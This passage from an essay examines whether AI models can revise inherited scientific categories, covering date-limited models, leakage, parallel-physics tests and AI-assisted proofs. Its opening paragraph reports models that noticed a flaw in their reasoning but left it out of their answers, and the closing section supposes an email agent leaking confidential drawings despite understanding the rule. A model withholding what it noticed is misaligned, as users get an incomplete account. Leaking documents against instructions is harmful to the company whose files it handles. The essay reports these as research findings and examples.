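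Models sometimes notice a problem but don't mention it in their answer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models that accept images on tasks with an unstated flaw, such as a request about an object that was not there. GPT-4o identified the flaw in its written reasoning 40.9 per cent of the time, but mentioned it in its final answer only 17.7 per cent of the time. The gap for OpenAI's o3 was about 15 percentage points. Open models had almost no gap because they seldom noticed the flaw. The paper suggests that training to comply with users may discourage the stronger models from objecting.

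Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, measured in the same answers whether models recognised a revision to medical guidance and whether they used it. For each of 1,709 revisions, they gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, and had another model grade the resulting recommendations. The best of the 14, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the revision in 98.0 per cent of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9 per cent. The gap was wider for the small model Qwen3-4B, which recognised the revision in 90.8 per cent of cases and fully incorporated it in 58.5 per cent.

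Only a minority of these failures suggest that old beliefs persist. Qwen3-4B fell short of full incorporation in 41.5 per cent of its answers but retained outdated content in 5.9 per cent. More often, it left out a condition or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. Such errors can still harm patients, and two clinicians who checked a sample judged 61 of 144 incomplete answers clinically incorrect. Telling the model to prioritise the revised evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3 per cent but did not significantly increase full incorporation.

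A questionnaire can also make a model look worse than its behaviour does, as it did for Gemini Pro in one study. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, had Gemini Pro and GPT-4 play the parts of 222 medical trainees, rate patients' pain, and then judge statements about race and biology. Gemini Pro endorsed 24 per cent of the false statements, GPT-4 9 per cent and the real trainees 12 per cent. Overall, pain ratings did not differ by the patient's race. But across people and models together, more false beliefs were associated with lower ratings for Black patients, a link that the average ratings alone would have hidden. The estimate for GPT-4 alone was far too imprecise to show whether it followed this pattern.

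A proper test for jade would need two separate conversations with the same model. In one, the researcher asks what jade is. In the other, she reports an invented finding that depends on composition, such as that jadeite absorbs a particular wavelength of infrared light, and asks which other stones probably do the same. If the model explains in the first conversation that jade is two minerals, but in the second names nephrite ahead of stones closer to jadeite in composition, it has stated the correction without applying it. She should then repeat the second conversation with a finding about toughness. Nephrite is a good answer there, so a model that refused to generalise would be overcorrecting. None of the studies above ran this pair of tests on jade or on any of the animal groups that zoologists abandoned.

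## Tests with models trained only on old texts

The closest thing to an experiment on the conservatism objection uses a date-limited model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen year. The model has the old categories without the later corrections, so researchers can show it the evidence that made people change a category and see whether it makes the same change. When a model trained on modern text uses a corrected category, nobody can tell whether it could have worked out the correction itself, because it may have copied the correction from its training text.

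*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to answer as if it were living in an earlier year, such as 1899, does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is connected to the question only causally. For example, a model told that it is 1913 might never mention the First World War and still advise against buying German government bonds. Such instructions would, however, be cheaper than training a model only on old texts.

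The model's training text has to end before the correction. A model trained on text up to 1930 can't be used for tests about jade or the relativistic formula for momentum, because writers had described both corrections by then. It could be tested on reptiles, since Hennig didn't set out his method until 1950, or on continental drift, which many geologists still rejected in 1930.

### The Einstein test

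Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing for general AI by training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He made the suggestion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a feature by Philip Ball in *Nature*. Such tests are now known as Einstein tests.

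In a more detailed version, a committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one. It collects everything people knew beforehand and gives the AI system the unsolved problems of the time. The committee must not point to the facts that turned out to matter, because the original scientists had no such help. The system may ask for experiments, and the committee supplies the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. To pass, the system must produce something formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

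Passing under these rules would be impressive, but a failure would be hard to interpret. A system that noticed a faulty category but could not replace it would get the same result as one that never noticed a problem.

The cutoff year also affects how much is left to discover. Einstein thought of the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907, and by the middle of 1911 he had published a prediction that gravity bends light. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore learn these first steps from its training text, if that text included the German physics journals.

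### talkie, a model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the best-documented date-limited model, in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and legal cases. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright on works up to then has expired.

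Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation as talkie. The download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

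Levine and colleagues suspect the rest of the gap comes from differences in subject matter and from badly transcribed text. Every page of talkie's training text had to be transcribed from paper, and older transcription software makes many mistakes. In their experiments, models trained on this software's output learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into old books.

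They then measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The measure is

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / (length of the text in bytes),

where a byte is roughly one letter. Suppose one 100-letter description scores 1.0 and another of the same length scores 1.2. The model then gives the second a probability about a million times lower, because the extra 0.2 bits per letter add up to 20 bits, and 2²⁰ is about a million. Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

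This shows that talkie lacks much knowledge from after its cutoff, but not that old categories limit it. A description of a space flight is surprising partly because it contains new words and names. The rise in surprise is also weak evidence of a clean cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, reports a similar test on chronicles that historians compiled later. The model's surprise began to rise before 1840, because most of its material on the Qing dynasty came from court chronicles that stop at 1820. Surprise also rose in other models of older text, including one trained on a collection that contained the test chronicle.

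The programming test is more relevant to new predicates. Levine and colleagues gave date-limited models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The date-limited models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. For example, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

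So when the prompt contains examples, a model can use a notation that never appeared in its training text, at least in a small way. But Python, like "is radioactive", had no older rival that led to conflicting predictions, so this did not test the conservatism objection.

### Machina Mirabilis and the physics of 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tested ideas that did have older rivals. He trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. Its training text put it in much the same position as the physicists in the momentum example.

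Zhang reports that Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena that physicists could already observe at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by supposing that light carries energy in separate units, or quanta, whose size depends on the light's frequency. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. A person in a closed lift cannot tell whether it is standing on the Earth or accelerating through empty space, because objects fall to the floor the same way in both cases.

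These two problems test different things. Measurements of the photoelectric effect contradict the older theory that light is only a continuous wave, since brighter light of the same colour releases more electrons but not faster ones. Goodman's rule would therefore exclude the old theory, and a model that fails here has not invented a replacement. The lift problem is consistent with Newton's physics, which also predicts that all objects fall at the same rate. A model that answers in Newton's terms has kept an established theory that still fits the evidence, which is closer to what we would expect if the objection were right.

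A model given the lift thought experiment also has less to work out than Einstein did, because seeing that the experiment mattered was a large part of his discovery.

Machina Mirabilis mostly failed. Its most promising answer was that light in the photoelectric effect breaks up into many independent pulses, which Zhang considers close to the idea of quanta. More often, the model imitated the wording of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

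Even the good answer may be less original than it looks. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model could have learned this description from its training text and applied it to ordinary light, which would be a reasonable use of an old category on a new problem. But Stokes's pulses lacked the part of Einstein's idea that explained the measurements, which is that each quantum carries a fixed amount of energy that depends on the light's frequency. A grader who knows about quanta can easily read them into the word "pulses", so a fair test would ask the model for a prediction, such as what happens to the speed of the electrons when the light gets brighter.

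### Whether the failures show more than a weak model

Machina Mirabilis responded to new evidence with old phrases. A critic of language models could say that the conservatism objection predicts exactly this, but a model that is bad at reasoning would do the same, whatever its categories.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared several date-limited models, including their own TypewriterLM and Hla's model, which they list as GPT-1900. The table shows the models' scores, before any later tuning, on the harder half of a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

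| Model | Training text ends | Weights (billions) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Machina Mirabilis) | 1900 | 3.3 | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 52% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on school science questions. It was therefore unlikely to discover relativity, and its failure to do so is very weak evidence about inherited categories. Talkie did better, but Qwen3-4B, a small modern model with less than a third as many weights as Talkie, did much better still.

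Part of the difference comes from the wording of the tests. Luo and colleagues took another test, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation, and rewrote it in old-fashioned English. Accuracy rose from 32 to 36 per cent for GPT-1900 and fell from 66 to 54 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Models trained on old texts are therefore somewhat more capable than modern tests suggest, but Qwen3-4B still scored slightly higher than talkie in the older English.

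Two other experiments show that AI can fail at this kind of discovery even when old vocabulary is not the cause. In one, which Zhang also describes, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. Because it learned from orbits rather than old books, inherited vocabulary cannot explain the failure.

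In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha describes trying the opposite approach, using a modern model that had all the right concepts. He simulated 30 years of observations of the sun and a planet like Mars, removed the labels and told ChatGPT Pro that the numbers came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. He wanted to know whether it would find that the planets move in ellipses, as Kepler had from similar data. After 67 minutes, it produced a model in which circles are added to circles, which amounts to putting the sun at the centre, but it did not find the elliptical orbits. This was one informal trial, and Panchekha thinks he may have made it too hard by hiding the fact that the measurements were angles on a sphere. But ChatGPT had certainly learned about ellipses from its training text, so knowing a good category was not enough for it to recognise where the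 category applied.

### Whether a success would show more than leakage

If a date-limited model did state a later discovery, researchers would have to show that the discovery was not in its training data. Keeping later information out is difficult. One version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws, though it got several dates wrong. The full-sized model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Zhang says it can sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

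Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, TypewriterLM, to library records. The catalogue date for a journal or other series may be the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s can therefore pass as text from before 1913, which is how information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM. Editors' introductions and footnotes in reprinted books can also contain later information.

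The measured leaks look small. Luo and colleagues asked talkie about 1,025 events from after its cutoff, and it gave correct information about roughly nine of them (0.9 per cent). But by the same standard it recalled only 53 per cent of the earlier events, although its training text probably covered most of them. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about 1.7 per cent of the later events leaked (0.9/0.53). The true share could well be higher, because an event that appears in a few misdated volumes is harder to learn than one that appears in thousands of newspapers. Even if few events leaked, a single misdated physics textbook could spoil a test on relativity.

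Later knowledge can also enter after pretraining, when developers tune a model to answer questions. When Luo and colleagues also required the right year, tuning raised talkie's recall of earlier events from 2.9 to 34.5 per cent. But developers usually tune a model with the help of a modern one. Hla tuned his model on answers that modern models had written freely, so a physics answer that sounds ahead of its time could come partly from them.

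Levine and colleagues first tuned talkie on question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then used one version of Claude to grade its answers and another to generate practice conversations. They accept that this shaped talkie in unhistorical ways, and a smaller version ended up answering in bulleted lists. Luo and colleagues more strictly allowed only answers made from the words of a passage from before 1913, apart from a few function words such as "the". This protects much better against leaks, although TypewriterLM still recalled only 6 per cent of earlier events with the right year after tuning.

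Researchers could avoid these problems by testing the strongest modern models on discoveries made after their training cutoffs, so that failures couldn't be blamed on a small model or poor transcriptions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) did this, and its title states the conclusion. It counts an answer as leaked only if the answer contains the exact name of something that came out after the cutoff and that the model could not have invented independently. This rule avoids wrongly flagging a model that had the same idea as later researchers, but it would miss a leaked idea that the model expresses in its own words. Testing on such recent discoveries also gives few chances to study category revision, since scientists seldom abandon an important kind within a year or two of a model's cutoff.

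Large modern models are also better than talkie at many tasks that involve describing the past. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, found that recent reasoning models scored above 90 per cent on filling gaps in historical passages and on historical knowledge. Talkie was only modestly good even at writing in the style of a given decade. Its training text runs from 1831 to 1930, probably with more from the later decades, so it mixes the categories of several generations. Researchers therefore have to choose between a weak model trained on few later corrections and a strong one trained on nearly all of them.

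### A control that would separate the explanations

The modern twin controls for talkie's size but not for its categories, because web text differs from old books in subject matter, spelling and quality as well as in the corrections it contains. A series of models with the same design but different cutoffs would be better. Luo and colleagues mention one such family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. If a model's predictions changed just after a correction entered the training text, while its other abilities stayed the same, the correction would be the likely cause. It would be better still to train two models on the same old texts and add a small set of documents explaining the correction to the training text of only one.

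Neither comparison shows whether a model could make the correction from evidence. To test that, researchers need two problems with the same structure, only one of which involves an old category. For talkie, that category could be reptiles. A researcher could tell the model about several invented proteins that occur in crocodiles and birds but not in lizards, then say that crocodiles have another protein and ask whether birds or lizards are more likely to have it. In a second conversation, she would present the same pattern with made-up animal names, as Sobotka and colleagues did with their invented family tree.

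| With real animals | With made-up names | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still chooses lizards | Follows the evidence | The old category is in the way |
| Still chooses lizards | Does not follow the evidence | The model is too weak |
| Follows the evidence | Follows the evidence | The model can set the old category aside |
| Chooses birds before seeing any evidence | Follows the evidence | The model learned the grouping from text |

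The last result would not prove that modern text had leaked, because Huxley had grouped birds with reptiles in the 1860s and talkie's training text may well include his arguments. To test whether a model in the third row was using the evidence, the researcher could change the evidence so that crocodiles share their proteins with frogs. A model that still chose birds would be relying on something it had learned earlier. The same check would work for Hla's physics problems if the researcher altered the measurements to fit a law nobody has published.

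Talkie may not be capable enough for this test, but the test requires far less ability than discovering relativity. If talkie failed, the made-up names would show whether lack of ability was the cause. The published reports on talkie and Machina Mirabilis describe no test with such a control.

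## Whether inherited concepts limit today's models in research

A modern model has read about relativity, the two jades and the crocodile's relation to birds, so these old corrections can't show whether it could make a new one. To make a new one in research, it would have to find that concepts scientists use now are wrong and replace them, which is different from solving a problem someone has already posed in those terms.

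An example from 19th-century mathematics shows the difference. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, apart from their order. This fails in a larger number system that also contains √−5, where 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. Someone who was asked whether factorisation is unique in this system could answer "no", give that example and stop. Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind went on to introduce new objects, now called ideals, that do factorise in only one way.

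### Einstein without an error to correct

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues that language models cannot take this second kind of step in physics. His test case is general relativity. He distinguishes between induction, which draws a rule from many cases, deduction, which works out what follows from a rule, and abduction, which proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. He thinks AI is good at induction and is rapidly mastering deduction.

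Zahavy accepts that a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even have avoided a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but dropped them, wrongly believing that they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. But according to Zahavy, a model could not come up with the physical assumptions itself.

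Zahavy's main evidence is that Newton's theory showed almost no sign of failing. The only known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. Similar reasoning had led them to Neptune in 1846. A system that only tried to fit the data better would have had almost nothing to improve, and Zahavy suspects it would have kept Newton's law and added Vulcan.

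Einstein did have another reason to look for a new theory. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which fits badly with the theory of electromagnetic fields and with special relativity. Zahavy thinks a model that searched the literature for contradictions could find one like this, but it would still have to choose how to resolve it. Einstein treated acceleration and gravity as equivalent. This explained why the mass that resists a push always equals the mass that gravity pulls on, an equality that physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion. Unlike the scientists who split jade into two categories, Einstein joined two that physicists had kept apart.

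Einstein found this principle by imagining what a falling observer would feel. Zahavy concludes that AI needs a simulated physical world where it can intervene, for example by cutting the cable of a lift.

The history shows that the data alone did not force physicists to adopt the new theory, but it is much weaker evidence that language models cannot take such a step. Zahavy describes no experiment and relies heavily on Einstein's own account of how he thought. Another reasoner might have reached the same principle from reading that inertial and gravitational mass are always equal. Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that discovery in mathematics may start from more abstract material, so a success in mathematics would not refute him.

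### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Even if models can form new concepts, scientists who use them might study fewer things. Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that AI use was associated with an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but their work was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. This is evidence of narrowing, but it doesn't show that inherited concepts were the cause. The papers cover several decades of AI, most of it before language models, and a shortage of data would keep researchers away from a topic whatever they called it.

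The mathematician Terence Tao has described another way that AI could hold back new ideas. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. In a post of 3 September, Tao (2026) explained that the answer would hardly change weather forecasting, because engineers and forecasters already know how well their simulations work. He valued the problem as a source of further advances, and worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. Five days later, OpenAI announced such a solution. If Tao is right, AI can slow the growth of new concepts by removing a reason for people to develop them, even if inherited concepts don't limit the AI itself.

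### Physics with unfamiliar laws

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Dong Zhang (2026) tested whether models can work out laws that contradict the physics they have learned. He described three worlds in everyday language without telling the models the rules.

In the first world, force is proportional to velocity (F = mv) instead of acceleration (F = ma). A block moves at full speed the moment someone pulls it and stops the moment the pull ends. The second world follows Aristotle, so heavier bodies fall faster, and smoke rises because its natural place is above. In the third, Decay World, every directly measurable quantity, such as the swing of a pendulum or the temperature of a cup, shrinks by 1 per cent a second without any cause.

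Each trial had four stages. The model proposed rules to explain 10 to 12 observations, restated them precisely enough for someone else to apply, used them to predict new situations, and looked for mistakes in its own work. Each stage took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had only its earlier written answers to work from. Dong Zhang banned the model from using words such as "inertia" and "friction", even to deny them. Two language models graded the answers, and a human audit settled their disagreements.

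A trial passed only if the model succeeded at all of the first three stages. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to form a compact, organised set. The table shows how many of each model's five trials passed.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

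The models returned to familiar physics, some much more than others. In the F = mv world, Gemini returned to F = ma in four of its five trials. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in every trial but failed three only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. If we ignore organisation, nine of the 15 trials in this world would have passed.

Some of these mistakes are more reasonable than they look, because ordinary mechanics with heavy friction nearly fits many of the observations. A spoon in honey, for example, also stops almost as soon as the push ends. A physicist who read the observations might well suspect friction before giving up F = ma.

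Aristotle's world tests whether a model can reason within a theory that modern books nearly always present as a mistake. GPT-5.5 passed four of five trials, so at least one model could do this. Claude was less consistent. In one trial it predicted how a feather would fall in an airless chamber, although an Aristotelian would say that no such chamber can exist. In another, it said it would not use the standard answer about a feather and an iron ball, and Dong Zhang counted this as a leak too. That seems too strict, because a model can mention the standard answer to set it aside.

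Decay World gives the clearest evidence of a slip. The models made 60 numerical predictions there and never got the direction of change wrong, but 23 had the wrong size. The most common error was to apply the decay to some hidden energy and calculate the measured quantity from that. For example, if a spring swings 10 cm to each side and the rule shrinks the swing by 1 per cent a second, it should swing 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Energy depends on the square of the swing, so if the energy shrank by 1 per cent a second instead, the spring would still swing about 6 cm.

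The score of zero understates how often the models' predictions were right, because one wrong prediction fails the whole trial. If each numerical prediction had an independent 37 in 60 chance of being right, a model would get all four in a trial right only about 14 per cent of the time.

The models were worst at detecting their own errors. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained a mistake in the first three stages, and in 22 of them the model's review found nothing wrong. Revising a category starts with noticing that it has failed. But no trial showed the model how its predictions had turned out, so Dong Zhang tested whether models can find an unfamiliar rule and keep to it, not whether they would give up a familiar one after it failed. He ran only five trials for each model in each world and did not test Claude Fable, which produced a striking mathematical result that same month.

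### What the new mathematical results are made of

That result was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns maps that turn several numbers into several others using only addition and multiplication. Such a map is locally reversible if you can recover the exact input from the output and a rough idea of the input. The conjecture was that any of these maps that is locally reversible everywhere is also reversible overall.

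Fable's map takes three numbers to three numbers and is locally reversible everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the counterexample independently by computer and notes that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

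In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao shows that school algebra explains much of the counterexample. The cubic x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 equals (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), so we can split it into a linear factor and a quadratic in three ways, depending on which of the three becomes the linear factor. Someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which pair it came from, but can recover the pair if they also know roughly what it was, because a small change to the factors moves each root only a little. Multiplying a linear factor by a quadratic is therefore reversible locally but not overall, provided that the factors share no root and that some condition fixes their scale. Tao gets both from the resultant, a standard quantity that detects shared roots.

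The last step is to cut this construction down to three dimensions so that the inputs fill ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows by calculation that one choice works, but he calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

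So mathematicians can understand most of the counterexample using concepts they already had. This does not show that Fable used those concepts to find it, because the mathematicians worked out their explanation afterwards. Tao thinks it very unlikely that Fable found it by brute force, since more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel.

Tao (2026) also describes recent work on fluids that uses existing ideas in a new way. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster proved with considerable help from AI that several kinds of ideal fluid can break down when a smooth outside force acts on them. According to Tao, they extended Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach, which builds a flow by repeatedly adding small, fast ripples that the slower motion then amplifies. The earlier work needed a rougher outside force.

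Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November 2026. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. At 9/4, doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8, whereas the school method multiplies it by eight. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since confirmed with their own proof that it works. The November proof adds the claim that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so AI does not simply repeat the answer that experts favour. But whatever ideas the proof contains, it answers, in mathematicians' own terms, a question they had been working on since 1969, when Volker Strassen first beat the school method.

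### The Riemann hypothesis and its old definitions

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof made with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar problem about polynomials. His method depends on repeated roots. The polynomial (x − 1)², for example, has the root 1 twice, but whole numbers have nothing that behaves in quite the same way. Alpöge had new ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the work towards a similar setting for the full problem. Claude then suggested imitating repeated roots with a long chain of theta lifts, which are established constructions that each turn one highly symmetric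 function into another. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about a thousand when X is a million.

In their first reactions, mathematicians also said the argument uses a great deal of existing theory. Torres (2026) collects several of these reactions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Tao's first impression was that it uses much of the Langlands program, a large network of links between number theory and the study of symmetry.

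This doesn't rule out a new concept. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the Lean community left its new ideas for later work to explain. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results by how well "digested" they are and places this proof last. A long Lean proof contains many definitions of its own. If mathematicians find that one helps with other problems, Claude may have introduced a useful concept without anyone noticing.

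Solving a famous problem is limited evidence about replacing terms, because a proof can introduce new concepts but can't change the question. According to Torres, two programs confirmed that the proof establishes the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's mathematical library. Another check made sure that nobody had altered a key definition to make the statement trivially true. A proof that changed what "prime" means would have failed these checks.

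The proof weakens the argument that established ideas leave AI able to solve only convenient problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that critics could once suspect AI of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem that people had most often named in advance. However, Zahavy's claim is about forming new assumptions, and no one had to replace the Riemann hypothesis with a better question to prove it.

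Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, after a move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go experts in 2016. Move 37 was original, but it followed the rules of Go. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI could leave mathematics "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. The comparison with Go leaves out work like Kummer's and Dedekind's, which introduced new concepts, because Go players don't change the rules.

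### Searches that depend on an older idea

AI has had a different sort of success with elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Some have infinitely many solutions in fractions, and a curve's rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude beat that record within days.

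By November 2026 the record rank was 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part, estimates that he and others have searched about 10 billion billion curves. They found three of rank at least 32. All the new record curves came from Elkies's 2006 technique, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface in the right way. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb calls AI a real participant in the search, but points out that a person built the surface two decades ago.

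Here AI has made an old idea far more productive. Li has also found several other surfaces that work about as well as Elkies's, so the search has begun to extend the technique. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and Blair Butler, who helped find one of the three curves, thinks the answer needs a "genuine new idea". But his collaborator Lewis Combes sees no sign that any person or computer has one, so the lack of such an idea is poor evidence that old concepts restrict AI more than they restrict people.

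Earlier AI work on the same curves did lead to a new concept, with human help. In 2022 researchers used statistics and AI to find patterns in elliptic curves that the Institute for Advanced Study describes as completely unexpected. No one had posed a problem that these patterns answered, and mathematicians had no term for them. AI helped reveal the patterns, and people named them murmurations, after flocks of starlings, and began to study them. Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) reported that mathematicians were still working to explain them fully.

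### Features that people cannot recognise

Neural networks can also predict with features for which people have no concept. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner starts from pictures that fool image classifiers. In one case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to see, and a network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

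Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that such networks had often learned features that carry real information about what a picture shows, even though people can't recognise them. Most researchers had assumed that the networks had picked up meaningless noise from their training pictures. Networks that the team trained only on altered pictures still classified ordinary new pictures well. When the team trained networks on pictures without the features that people can't recognise, the networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

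Buckner connects this with Quine, who defended our inborn sense of similarity only as a useful starting point. A network might start elsewhere and do better. Buckner's example is protein folding, where an early version of DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best conventional methods on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that it relied on complex patterns spread along the whole protein chain.

This also complicates Goodman's account, because scientists who rely on a network's predictions could be entrenching a class they can neither name nor recognise.

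A feature can help with prediction and still be a poor basis for science. Buckner compares such features to lens flare, the streaks of light that a camera's lens adds to a photograph. The streaks show where the sun was, but they weren't in the sky. Buckner calls these by-products artefacts, and he warns against dismissing a feature as an artefact merely because people can't see it. Some birds, for example, see colour differences in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

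Buckner's examples are networks that learn from images and proteins. A language model learns mostly from words that people chose, so its features probably stay closer to human categories, although nothing in pretraining forces them to match. Buckner suggests telling real features from artefacts by checking whether very different networks learn the same feature, and whether changing it in the world has the expected effect. For a protein, a biologist could alter the part of the chain that a network relies on and see whether the protein folds as the network predicts.

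## The case that shared human categories make AI safer

A network that relies on features people can't recognise may predict very well, but it will be hard for people to instruct and check. The safety argument for human categories starts from this difficulty. The categories don't have to be the best ones for science, as long as people and the system apply them to the same cases.

### Why shared groupings make a system predictable

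Suppose a company tells an AI agent that handles its email never to send confidential documents outside the firm, and gives employment contracts, payroll files and medical notes as examples. The company expects the agent to hold back other confidential documents too, such as the drawings for an unreleased product. An agent that groups documents as people do will hold them back. Another agent might have learned to hold back only documents that name an employee. It would handle every example correctly but send out the drawings.

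The company has run into Goodman's riddle, because its examples fit both groupings. People can teach one another from a few examples only because they tend to project the same predicates. The luck objection is much weaker for this purpose. The category "confidential" may be an accident of office history, but the agent needs the grouping its instructors use, whether or not a better one exists.

An agent that shares the company's category will still make mistakes, but mostly in cases where people would hesitate too. A manager can guess that a half-finished press release is a doubtful case and ask to approve it herself. With the other agent, she would have no reason to think the drawings needed checking. If the agent keeps notes on its reasoning, she can tell from "this isn't confidential" what it is about to do only if it uses the word as she does.

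In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a 16th-century alchemist meeting a 21st-century chemist. Both know the same materials well, but the alchemist would probably learn little from watching the chemist run reactions, and the two would struggle to tell each other what they value.

All this concerns misunderstanding, not disobedience. An agent can know exactly what the company means by "confidential" and leak the drawings anyway.

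### Goals that outlive their categories

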